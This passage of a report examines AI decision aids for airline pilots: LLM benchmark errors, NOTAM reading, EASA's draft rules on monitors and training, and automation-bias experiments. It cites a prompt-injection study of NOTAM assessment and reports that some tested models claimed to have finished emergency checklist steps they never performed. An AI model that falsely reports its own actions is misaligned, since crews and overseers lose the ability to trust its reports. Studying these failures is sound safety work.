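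In the first scenario, an engine failure after take-off from Geneva, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with the baseline. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Those with hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although this could be chance (*p* = 0.07). Many of them had already picked Casablanca during normal flight, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

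Seventeen pilots asked what the assistant's figures covered, for example whether "fuel at destination" included the final reserve. A crew can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct figure if they misunderstand what it covers.

### Why fluent advice can be wrong

A language model gives its advice in sentences rather than a table. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects one to a flight simulator. The assistant takes in live flight data and weather, retrieves passages from aircraft manuals and regulations, and writes a recommendation for the pilot.

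A language model learns from large amounts of text which words tend to follow others. It then builds an answer one word or part of a word at a time, picking each from those it rates as likely to come next. The model produces "the main runway is open" and "the main runway is closed" in the same way, and both are equally good English. Fluent wording therefore shows that the model has learned how aviation advice usually sounds, but it is no evidence that the runway is open. An unsure colleague may hesitate, but a model's wording can be as smooth when it is wrong as when it is right.

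In an extreme case from *PilotBench* (2026), a test of flight-path prediction, the small and now old model GLM-4-9B-Chat followed the required answer format, but only 0.7% of its entries were valid.

Asking the model how sure it is does not solve the problem, because the model generates "95% certain" in the same way as the rest of the answer. Like any confidence display, the figure has to be calibrated. Brooker and Hughes (2026) note in *Pre-Flight* that models frequently express high confidence that their accuracy does not justify.

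Retrieving documents helps because it gives the crew a source to check. But the model can still misread a passage, and the passage may be out of date.

### Error rates on aviation tasks

Brooker and Hughes gave 44 models 300 multiple-choice questions, mostly on airport ground operations and regulations. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 82.7%, while aviation professionals scored around 95% in an informal quiz at a conference. OpenAI has since released stronger models. The test's answer key was also incorrect for two of the nine questions that every model in the main analysis was marked wrong on.

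Knowing a rule is also different from carrying out a procedure. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 73 emergencies in simulated cockpits of two light aircraft. The models could read instruments and operate switches but had no handbook or checklist, so an assistant that retrieves manuals might do better. A run succeeded only if every required setting was right at the end and the model had broken no safety rule.

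GPT-5.6-sol did best, succeeding in 72.6% of runs. Each model attempted every task three times, and GPT-5.6-sol succeeded all three times on only 53.4% of tasks. It broke a safety rule in fewer than 3% of runs. In two-thirds of the failures across all 12 models, the model achieved the critical outcomes, such as restarting an engine, but left other items undone.

The researchers read 557 failed runs by four other models: qwen3.7-max, deepseek-v4-pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. They found several kinds of error, and a run could contain more than one:

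- In 54% of the runs, the model skipped a step that it had performed in another run of the same kind of emergency, or changed a correct setting to a wrong one, without giving a reason.
- In 39%, it gave a plausible reason for doing something that conflicted with the aircraft's handbook. For example, deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery off while restoring power after an electrical fire, because switching it off had been part of the fire procedure.
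- In some runs, the model reported a step as complete that it had never carried out.
- Others misread the aircraft's state. In one run, qwen3.7-max dismissed an active fire warning as left over from a fire that was already out.

Some of the plausible but wrong reasons appeared in at least three of the four models. In the kinds of emergency where this happened, even GPT-5.6-sol succeeded only 40% of the time, against 80% on a comparison set. A second language model is therefore not a fully independent check on the first.

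For diversions, the most relevant results concern NOTAMs, which are notices to crews about temporary changes such as a closed runway. Each has a coded line (QMRLC means a closed runway), start and end times, and an abbreviated free-text description. A reader often has to combine the notice with current airport data to work out its effect. *NOTAM-Evolve* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) raised a model's accuracy at this by 30.4 percentage points with specialised training.

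Brooker (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, tested seven models on real US notices. On 40 unaltered notices, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and qwen3.8-27b never rated a restriction as less serious than its code implied. GPT-6 Luna did so once and gpt-oss-20b six times. The first five did well, but no errors in 40 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. Brooker stated the current time in every prompt and adjusted the dates so that every notice was in force. The test therefore does not show whether the models would recognise a notice that had expired or that the airport had replaced.

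In an earlier round with simplified, synthetic notices, nearly all the prompts in one set contained no notice for the airport in question, so the right answer was that there was no data. How often models wrongly declared the airport normal varied widely. Two open models, qwen3-32b and gpt-oss-20b, did so in 87% and 95% of cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna did so in 1%, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

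The models' warnings were hard to interpret. With ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an anomaly in all 60 unaltered notices. Most of these reports were about the data, such as coordinates being incomplete. When Brooker's instructions also listed ordinary remarks that the models should not flag, the count fell to zero for Opus and 34 for Haiku. A crew can learn little from such an assistant's warning unless they know what it normally flags.

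### An invented example: the runway that had not reopened

This example is fictional, and its times are illustrative. At 13:10, a passenger on a cruising airliner shows signs of a stroke. Eastfield airport is 18 minutes away, and Westhaven is 27 minutes away in the opposite direction. The aircraft needs 1,900 metres to land. Eastfield's main runway is 2,800 metres long, and its other runway is 1,700 metres. The assistant recommends Eastfield, adding that the main runway reopened at 12:00 and leaves a margin of 900 metres.

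The assistant is using a notice it downloaded at 09:30, which closed the main runway until 12:00. At 10:40 the airport issued a replacement that extended the closure until 20:00. The assistant has read the old notice correctly, but the runway is still closed after 12:00.

| Cue or check | Time | What the crew would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The advice cites no source | A few seconds to notice, 20 seconds to ask for one | The assistant shows the old notice, which supports its answer |
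| The data have an old timestamp | A few seconds to notice, 1–2 minutes to download new notices | The new download shows the closure |
| The advice conflicts with the flight computer | About 1 minute to calculate the landing | There is no conflict, because the computer's database does not include temporary closures |
| The answer changes when the crew rewords the question | 20–30 seconds per question | The answer probably stays the same, because it relies on the same notice |
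| A controller disagrees | 30–60 seconds if the frequency is free | The main runway is closed |

The timestamp is the best clue on the screen if it shows the age of the data. If it shows when the answer was generated, it will read 13:10 and make old information look new. The crew can also open the notice and check the airport, the code and the validity times. If the notice expired only an hour ago, the crew has reason to look for a replacement.

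Conventional software can do part of this work. Brooker describes a check that decodes the coded line and sets a minimum severity, which would stop an assistant from presenting a closed runway as minor. The check would not help at Eastfield unless it also had the replacement notice.

The checks that fail here would catch other mistakes. The flight computer could expose a wrong fuel calculation or runway length, and repeating or rewording a question can expose errors that vary between answers. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, 44% to 89% of the steps a model omitted in a failed run, depending on the model, were performed in at least one of its other two runs. Comparing the runs would have revealed those omissions but not the others. The crew would still have to find out which answer was right.

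The crew can turn towards Eastfield at once and check on the way. If it learns of the closure two minutes later, it can still reach Westhaven 31 minutes after the emergency began, compared with 63 minutes if it learns only on arrival. A controller would probably mention the closure as soon as the crew asked for Eastfield. A controller is much less likely to catch a landing distance calculated without accounting for a brake failure, because only the crew and its systems have the figures.

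### Errors that leave no cue

Omissions are the hardest errors to see. In the Hanover scenario, every figure on the tablet could be right and the advice still poor if the assistant left a better airport off its list. Nothing on the screen would show the omission. An airport for which the assistant has received no notices may also look the same as one with no restrictions, unless the designer labels the two differently. The crew's tablet is not an independent check if it takes its notices from the same outdated feed as the assistant.

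Pilots can only catch such errors by thinking of the missing item themselves, which is harder once they have seen a recommendation. Some pilots in the 2024 experiment suggested showing the recommendation only after the crew had made its own choice. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet about a preferred airport so that the first officer can give an independent opinion. Zhang and colleagues note that such delays reduce over-reliance in other work but that users dislike them. A crew with smoke in the cabin may also not have time to choose an airport and then reconsider after seeing the recommendation.

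Pilots can do some of this thinking during cruise, as those who had already picked out Casablanca did, but a plan helps only if it suits the emergency. Before Hamburg closed, most pilots had prepared for an emergency that would force them to land quickly, so their plans were of little use when they needed an airport near their destination.

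## European rules on what pilots must be shown and taught

Europe does not yet have binding aviation rules specific to AI in the cockpit. EASA's 2024 concept paper, Issue 02, is the most detailed guide to what such rules may contain. It lists objectives for developers who want approval for a machine learning system. In November 2025 the agency published draft rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, and in June 2026 it released a draft of the next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03.

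### How each level changes the pilot's task

Issue 02 sorts AI systems by how much authority the user keeps, where authority means the ability to decide without the system's approval. The examples in the table below are EASA's, and the last column is derived from the authority each level leaves the user.

| Level | What the system does | Example | What the user has to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Pointing out nearby aircraft | Whether the information is right and complete |
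| 1B | Supports a decision | Suggesting a diversion airport | Whether the advice is sound, before acting on it |
| 2A | Acts under the user's direction | Setting up the aircraft for landing | Each decision and each action |
| 2B | Takes some decisions and shares tasks | A virtual co-pilot | Each action, and who is doing which task |
| 3A | Acts alone unless a person overrides it | Drones with one supervisor | Alerts |
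| 3B | Acts with nobody involved | Fully autonomous flight | Nothing |

At Level 2A, the pilot can check every decision. At Level 2B, the system makes some decisions fairly independently, so the pilot may learn of a bad one only when the system starts to act on it. The division of tasks can also change during the flight. EASA expects a new kind of omission error here, in which the pilot leaves one of their own tasks to the system.

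At Level 3A, the person depends almost entirely on alerts. Suppose alerts catch 95 of 100 faults. A pilot who is also watching the system might notice three of the other five and miss two, but the same person would miss all five if they stepped in only after an alert.

Issue 02 defined Level 3 but gave no guidance for it. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, the new draft describes two ways to oversee Level 3 systems. Either a remote person intervenes after an alert, or a separate system monitors them. A developer who chose the second would have to show that the monitor catches faults reliably, which the runway monitors did not do.

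EASA's AI levels do not measure how hard an error is to notice. EASA saw no need for new kinds of explanation at Level 1A because it expected pilots to use these systems much like existing equipment. But if a traffic display fails to show an aircraft, the pilot sees only an empty patch of screen, which usually means there is no traffic.

Pilots will probably encounter AI systems at the lower levels first. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway overrun alerts as a likely first approval, followed by traffic detection. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

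### The objectives on training and warnings

Issue 02 asks developers to build several monitors into an AI system. These check whether the inputs are inside the operational design domain (ODD), whether the outputs meet the expected performance, and whether the output confidence is high enough. Two further objectives cover what pilots should learn from the monitors:

- Under EXP-18, pilots' training and instructions should cover what to do about anything the ODD and confidence monitors may report.
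- Under EXP-19, users should receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough "to take appropriate corrective action in a timely manner".

For a runway finder, EXP-18 might lead to a procedure for what to do when the guidance disappears at 400 feet. EXP-19 might lead to a warning that the camera is outside its limits because the sun is low. EASA suggests ways to comply with many of its objectives, but not with these two.

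EXP-18 prepares pilots only for problems that a monitor detects. The three monitors that Dario and colleagues tested missed about half of the errors, and a pilot trained only to follow the procedure for each alert would not be ready for those. EXP-19 has a similar gap if developers read it literally, because it concerns operating conditions and so would not cover a model that marks a taxiway as the runway on a clear day.

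Other EASA objectives could help pilots catch errors that the monitors miss. EASA wants explanations that let users judge whether a decision is appropriate, and it suggests including the data sources and the factors the system considered. In the fictional Eastfield diversion, an explanation that listed data sources would have shown that the assistant was relying on a notice from 09:30. EASA also wants users to be able to ask for more detail.

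This takes time, and EASA sees no benefit in giving an explanation during a time-critical situation. Pilots then have to rely on what they learned beforehand about how the system works, which EASA calls "latent explainability". They therefore depend more on training during a landing than during cruise, but EXP-18 does not require them to learn how the system fails without an alert. EASA does warn that AI may fail in unexpected ways and that users may lack the training to recognise a chain of failures.

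### What happens after a failure

Under the objectives on failure management, HF-31 to HF-34, the system should show the user what went wrong, why, and how it affects the output. It should then propose a solution, such as a backup system or another source of information, and help carry it out. For example, a runway finder with a dirty lens might report that its position estimate is unreliable and suggest using the instrument landing system.

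This would save the crew from identifying the fault themselves, which most pilots in the Delft icing test could not do. However, the system can diagnose only a failure it has detected, and a general measure of how unfamiliar the input is may not reveal the cause. EASA also wants users to know when normal service will resume, but this information is of little use to a crew on final approach.

Issue 02 says a pilot would notice a spoken interface degrading when it needs several attempts to understand a request, because the cockpit is noisy or stress has changed the pilot's voice. EASA considers it unacceptable for the system to go silent, and wants it to measure how well the dialogue is going, announce when its accuracy is too low, and offer another way to communicate. Pilots can easily notice this kind of degradation because they know what they said, but that doesn't help them notice a wrong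 answer to a question the system understood.

Developers may also let pilots switch off an AI function so that its wrong outputs don't distract them, but pilots must first realise that the outputs are wrong.

Another objective, EXP-09, requires a way to record what the system did and how the user interacted with it. The records should show the nature, time and size of any deviation from expected behaviour, as well as longer-term trends. Airlines could use them to check how pilots use the system, and developers could use them to look for drift. Accident investigators would need enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs.

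Recording works even when no pilot has noticed or reported a problem. This would have been useful before the Amsterdam crash, because pilots had rarely reported the altimeter fault. Developers must also record what the monitors detected, so an airline could measure how long its pilots take to respond to an alert. The airline would have to compare the system's output with an independent source to find errors that caused no alert. Both analyses would help later crews rather than the crew on the recorded flight.

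### What the newer drafts keep and change

NPA 2025-07 would turn some of this guidance into detailed specifications. EASA wrote it in response to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. The proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article for drone pilots, it excludes systems that could fail catastrophically.

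The draft keeps the emphasis on explanations, which 120magl lists in the article on human-centred design along with shared situational awareness, changing task allocation and error management. It also keeps the requirement for records. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records.

It is less clear what has become of EXP-18, EXP-19 and the failure-management objectives. EASA told Halldale that operators must understand a system's limitations and be able to intervene safely, which is the purpose of EXP-18 and EXP-19. But this is a general aim, and neither Halldale nor 120magl mentions a required procedure for monitor outputs, a timely warning or a diagnosis of the failure.

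Proposed Issue 03 covers more technologies, including large language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also adds a Level 0 for AI that works in the background without direct contact with the user. mefby reports that the draft still calls for users to get the right information at the right moment, but does not describe how it treats the individual objectives, so Issue 02 remains the clearest statement of EXP-18 and EXP-19.

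Neither draft is final. The original deadline for comments on the NPA was 10 February 2026, according to 120magl, and EASA took comments on Proposed Issue 03 until 12 August. In its September paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggested that authorities ask, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" This test is more demanding than EXP-18, because a procedure can be correct as written and still take more time than the crew has.

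EASA planned a second NPA for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. 120magl says these areas include flight operations, so the second proposal could matter more to airline training than the first. But EASA did not include it in its September list of recent work.

### Where the pilots' associations disagree

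The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, want tighter limits. Their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, states that an AI system should "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome". The pilot should see how the system selected the options and the system's level of confidence in them, then choose one or none and start any action. Pilots must also be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output.

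This conflicts with Level 2, where EASA would let a system decide and act under supervision. ECA told Halldale that it would caution against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. The associations fear that shared decisions would make it unclear who is responsible, and that pilots might then choose what protects them from liability rather than what is safest.

The associations also differ from EASA on Level 1. EASA's examples of decision support include a single suggested radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes. On a strict reading, the associations would want more than one option. EASA wants explanations to include confidence information "as needed", whereas the associations want it shown with the options every time.

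The experiments only partly support these requirements. Zhang and colleagues' assistant could recommend several airports, but most pilots who had only its recommendations still overlooked the traffic at Hanover. Confidence information helped the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study but not the students in Tatasciore's. Overriding a system is useful only if the pilot has noticed the error and the override lasts. At Amsterdam, the override did not last.

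EASA has more difficulty addressing the associations' concern that a system outside its ODD may produce false answers without any warning to the user. Its answer is to monitor the inputs and the output confidence, but both monitors can miss the problem.

ECA and IFALPA consider "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-related uses if nobody can trace how they reach their output. EASA accepts that developers may not be able to explain a model fully, and lets them reduce the remaining risk with safeguards such as output monitoring and a conventional backup. Banning such models would rule out many neural networks, including some that perform well, but allowing them makes safety depend more on whether the safeguards work.

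The associations also want flight data to stay within the airline's monitoring programme unless pilots collectively consent to another use. But EASA expects developers to analyse data from everyday flights. Without that data, a developer might not discover that its model had begun to fail at an airport with new approach lights. Pilots may be less willing to consent, however, if they expect employers or prosecutors to use the records against them.

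### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is learning from individual projects before it writes general rules. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA uses "issue papers" to record how a particular applicant will show that a new technology meets existing requirements.

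The main example is Collins' neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. The company described the network's design, its operational design domain (ODD), the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on how to show compliance. Collins chose this function because the risk was low. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and a poor one would usually waste fuel rather than endanger the aircraft.

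The FAA's 2024 roadmap, like EASA's proposals, begins with models that do not learn in service. It also favours starting with less critical systems, though the FAA's 2026 report on runway alignment already considers the strictest assurance level. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not describe a general FAA counterpart to EXP-18. The agency could set training requirements case by case to suit each system, but pilots might then learn different procedures for similar alerts.

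EASA writes about human–AI teaming and expects AI systems to become teammates, while the FAA warns in its roadmap against treating AI as a person and places responsibility on its designers. The FAA's wording may better help pilots recognise failures, because a pilot who thinks of an AI assistant as a colleague may expect it to hesitate when it is unsure.

### Decisions left to developers and airlines

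EASA's objectives require monitors but do not set their alert thresholds or maximum rates for misses and false alarms. One developer could set the alert to trigger when confidence falls below 80%, and another below 60%. At 70%, only the first system would alert the pilot. The rates of misses and false alarms determine how much a pilot can rely on an alert, or on the absence of one.

EXP-19 calls for timely information but sets no time limit. In the earlier landing example, the aircraft lost about 300 feet between the start of the fault and the end of the descent. If the fault began at 400 feet, the descent would end only about 100 feet above the runway. To decide whether a warning is timely, a developer would have to measure how long ordinary crews take to notice it, check it and act.

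EXP-18 leaves training equally open. A developer could write a procedure for each alert, and an airline could teach it in a classroom. EXP-18 does not specify whether pilots must practise in a simulator, what they must achieve, or whether any exercise should include a failure with no alert. It also sets no interval for repeating the training. The same kind of gap left the captain at Amsterdam out of practice in stall recovery.

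## Laboratory training in which the aid fails

EASA's objectives don't specify whether pilots should practise with an aid that fails without an alert. In experiments published between 2006 and 2012, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied the effects of such practice. Most of their participants were engineering students, and the task was simulated process control, not flying. The results are relevant to how people learn to check an automated aid, but they don't show how well pilots would check one during an approach.

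### The task and the measure of checking

The students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, which keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then turns on an alarm, names the fault and, in most versions, lists the steps for dealing with it. The student orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds and works only if the diagnosis was right. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so they couldn't give the aid their full attention.

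Students could check each diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it and then appeared for 10 seconds, so the computer could record which readings each student opened. The researchers worked out which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis and calculated the share of these that the student had opened before ordering the repair. A student who opened three out of four scored 0.75. They took a low score as a sign of complacency about the diagnoses. To measure complacency about the alarm, they counted how many readings a student opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault, when everything still looked normal.

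The researchers decided when the aid, which was not a trained model, would fail. A student who opened the right readings could see that a wrong diagnosis didn't fit them. The experiments therefore cover errors that a user can catch by checking the data, and they can't show whether practice would help a crew whose assistant had left the best airport off its list.

### Practising with missed alarms

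Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 students and analysed the results of 23. They warned all the students that the diagnostic aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done. For the other half, the aid caught all ten.

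The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

| Behaviour in the test | Met missed alarms in training | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Share of necessary readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
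| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three in four | About three in four |

The figures for the first missed alarm correspond to two students out of 11 and eight out of 10, a large difference even for such a small experiment (*p* < 0.01). By the second missed alarm, three faults later, the students who had only been warned had nearly caught up. They seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had learned from the training. The advantage of training is that people can overlook their first failure in a simulator, where it does no harm.

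But practice with missed alarms did not make students check the diagnoses. The wrong diagnosis came straight after a missed alarm, when the students had fresh evidence that the aid could fail, and 74% still followed it. The students who caught it had already been checking more carefully, opening 89% of the necessary readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the wrong diagnosis.

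### Does the lesson carry over to other failures?

An earlier Berlin experiment, also with 24 people, used wrong diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms. Bahner and colleagues report that trainees who were given wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who were only warned about them. However, they did not look at the readings more often when no alarm was on.

In both experiments, practising a failure changed the behaviour that would have caught that failure and left the other behaviour unchanged. This is sensible up to a point, because trainees who have found the alarm unreliable have no particular reason to doubt the diagnoses, and calibrated trust should distinguish between functions that differ in reliability. But it makes the instructor's job harder, because one demonstration may not make trainees more careful in general. Pilots who had practised rejecting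 a diversion adviser's wrong choice of airport might still fail to watch the fuel when the adviser gave no information about it. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every automated function.

The evidence that practice helps is stronger than the evidence that the lesson doesn't carry over. With about 12 people in each group, an experiment is likely to detect only very large differences, roughly 1.2 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller carry-over. Bahner and colleagues also describe the earlier result about monitoring as exploratory, and they cite a 1996 study by Muir and Moray in which distrust spread from one function to another. It seems safer for an airline to assume no carry-over, because at worst it would run some unnecessary exercises.

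### What a single early failure changes

In the largest of the Berlin experiments, the researchers gave some students a wrong diagnosis at the very start and then watched how long the effect lasted. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe the results for 88 students, whom they had told that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis:

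| Correct diagnoses before the last one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had already reported on the same 88 students, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

The students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses also rated their trust in the aid about every half hour. An early failure sharply reduced their trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students with no early failure trusted the aid more and more until it failed at the end, when their trust fell slightly below its starting level.

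Students who had experienced an early failure continued to check the aid more than the others did, even as their trust returned. Over the whole two hours, they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. An airline that asked its pilots how much they trusted a system would therefore learn little about whether they were still checking it.

Manzey and colleagues conclude that the extra checking made errors less likely, but their figures leave some doubt. They measured the extra checking in the students who had 20 correct diagnoses, and nearly the same number in each of those groups followed the last wrong diagnosis (two against three). Almost all the benefit appeared in the students who had only five correct diagnoses. That may be chance, since the number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference overall, but the same pattern would appear if the protection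 wore off within two hours. The overall result is also fragile, because the researchers' test gives *p* < 0.03, while an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.05.

### Looking without noticing

Opening the right readings was not always enough. Straight after the last diagnosis, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis:

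- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they showed. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, although the display had shown a much lower figure.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and could not clearly explain the decision to follow it.

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings. The researchers call the problem "looking-but-not-seeing". Accepting the diagnosis could itself have caused some of the poor recall, if students then remembered the readings as matching it.

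Timing data from another experiment in the same paper make that explanation less likely. In that experiment, 42 students used an aid that gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen students followed the wrong diagnosis, including 11 who had opened every necessary reading. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who followed the aid spent no longer than usual. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to identify.

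A trainee pilot may look at the right instrument at the right moment out of habit, without comparing its reading with the aid's answer. An instructor may not be able to tell this from watching, and would have to ask the trainee what the instrument showed.

### Taking over after the aid has gone

The 42 students also had to manage without the aid afterwards, which tests a different skill from noticing that it is wrong. They had used three versions of it. One gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student approved them.

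All three groups still identified faults as accurately as they had before using the aid, and did so faster. When they controlled the system by hand, students who had carried out the actions themselves kept the oxygen within limits much better than at the start, while those whose aid had done it for them got slightly worse (*p* < 0.05). The loss was small after only two hours with the aid, but Manzey and colleagues warn that their experiment may underestimate it, because in real work such effects develop over months and years.

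A pilot could therefore recognise a failure quickly and still handle it badly. This matters more for EASA Level 2 systems, which carry out actions, than for systems that only inform or advise.

### First failures

People often do worst the first time a reliable aid fails, which researchers call the first-failure effect. How badly they do depends partly on how the aid fails. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) also used a process control simulation. Their aid worked perfectly for several trials and then gave either wrong advice or none.

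Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice. When the advice was missing, people took longer and were somewhat less accurate, probably because they had to start a diagnosis they were used to leaving to the aid. With wrong advice, they already had an answer and less reason to look for another. An exercise in which the runway guidance disappears would therefore prepare pilots for the easier kind of failure. Wickens and colleagues suggest that aids should show lower confidence in uncertain conditions.

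The order is different for systems that only give alerts. Wickens and colleagues note that false alarms from these systems cause more trouble than misses. An instructor can't rank failures by danger without considering what the system is for.

The rate of errors at a first wrong diagnosis also varied a great deal between the Berlin experiments, although the simulation was much the same:

| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
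|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses in training for half the group (24 people) | 21% |
| Missed alarms in training for half the group (23 people) | 74% |
| Three versions of the aid (42 people) | 43% |
| No earlier failure (44 of the 88 people) | 20% |

In the experiment with the 21% rate, half the participants had already encountered wrong diagnoses in training, which may have lowered the rate. The 20% rate came from students who had an extra day of practice and had to pass a skills test before taking part. Knowing the underlying system well may protect people as much as having seen the aid fail, but none of the experiments compared the two directly.

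### An unexpected truck on the runway

A landing simulation at NASA's Langley Research Center was closer to real flying, although the 60 participants were not pilots and the automation never failed. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues had each person complete the last five minutes of a landing twice. About 10 seconds before the first touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. In the second landing, a small aircraft flew across just above the runway. After each landing, the researchers asked participants whether they had seen anything on or above the runway.

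| Who controlled the aircraft | Missed the truck | Missed the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Automation controlled path and speed | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Participant steered, automation controlled speed | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Participant controlled both | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Missing the truck helped the people who were only monitoring but barely helped those flying by hand. Kennedy and colleagues attribute this difference to spare attention. The monitoring group could look outside more once they knew there was a reason to, and they rated the second landing as more mentally demanding than the first. Those flying by hand were already busy and had little attention to redirect.

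Here a lesson did carry over from a truck on the ground to an aircraft in the air. But both hazards appeared in the same place, and participants could tell from the question after the first landing where to look. The truck also came first for everyone, so the aircraft may simply have been easier to spot, although in that case the people flying by hand should have improved more. Even after a direct hint, half of the participants missed the second hazard.

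### How far this applies to pilots

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices are subject to complacency and automation bias, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiment with 88 students suggests that this is too pessimistic about training that includes a failure of the aid. The Berlin results support the review's conclusion about instructions, since the researchers warned every student to check the aid and many still followed it. In the Hanover diversion scenario, too, most of the pilots who had only the assistant's recommendations overlooked the traffic despite knowing its limits.

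The icing experiments give a reason for caution about failure training, because repeated failures evidently did not protect pilots reliably. Each pilot with Sarter and Schroeder's aid would have met about five wrong reports, yet pilots still stalled on most of the approaches where the aid was wrong. These pilots had to respond within seconds, while a student in Berlin could open four readings before ordering a repair. Failure training may work mainly where the trainee has time to check, in which case it would help more with diversion advice than with runway guidance at 300 feet.

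### Learning to distrust a good system

A trainee who has seen an aid fail may also start rejecting correct advice. The Berlin researchers recorded how often people accepted a wrong diagnosis but did not report how often trained people rejected a right one, so their results can't rule this out. It can happen quickly, as it did with the pilots who switched off their terrain warnings after one false alert.

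In the Berlin simulation, students were better off using the aid than rejecting it. Students with an aid identified nearly 100% of faults when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, compared with about 91% for students working alone. On those figures, the aid improves overall accuracy if it is right more than about four times in five, and it was right 18 times out of 19.

Training can give the wrong impression of how often a system fails. Bahner and colleagues' aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and a trainee could reasonably have concluded that it misses one in five. A certified system would have to fail far less often. An instructor can't reproduce a failure rate of one in 10,000 in a training session, so trainees would need to be told separately what the real rate is and in which conditions failures are more likely.

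Checking also takes effort. The students who had experienced missed alarms opened about a third more readings per minute than the others. In the experiment with 88 students, those who had seen an early failure checked more without taking measurably longer, but they could open all the readings they needed with a click. To check an aid, a pilot may have to ask a controller, download new notices or look up from the instruments during an approach.

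The experiments also do not show how long the habit would last. The students were tested at most a few hours after they first saw the aid fail, whereas a pilot might fly with a reliable system for months before it gives a wrong answer.

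## Airline simulator training for unexpected events

Airline pilots regularly practise handling failures in simulators, mostly failures of conventional equipment such as engines. They depend on this practice because serious failures are rare in service, and a pilot may never have an engine failure in an airliner. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* notes that fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in a recent five-year period. Whether the practice helps in a real emergency depends partly on how instructors present the failure.

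### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

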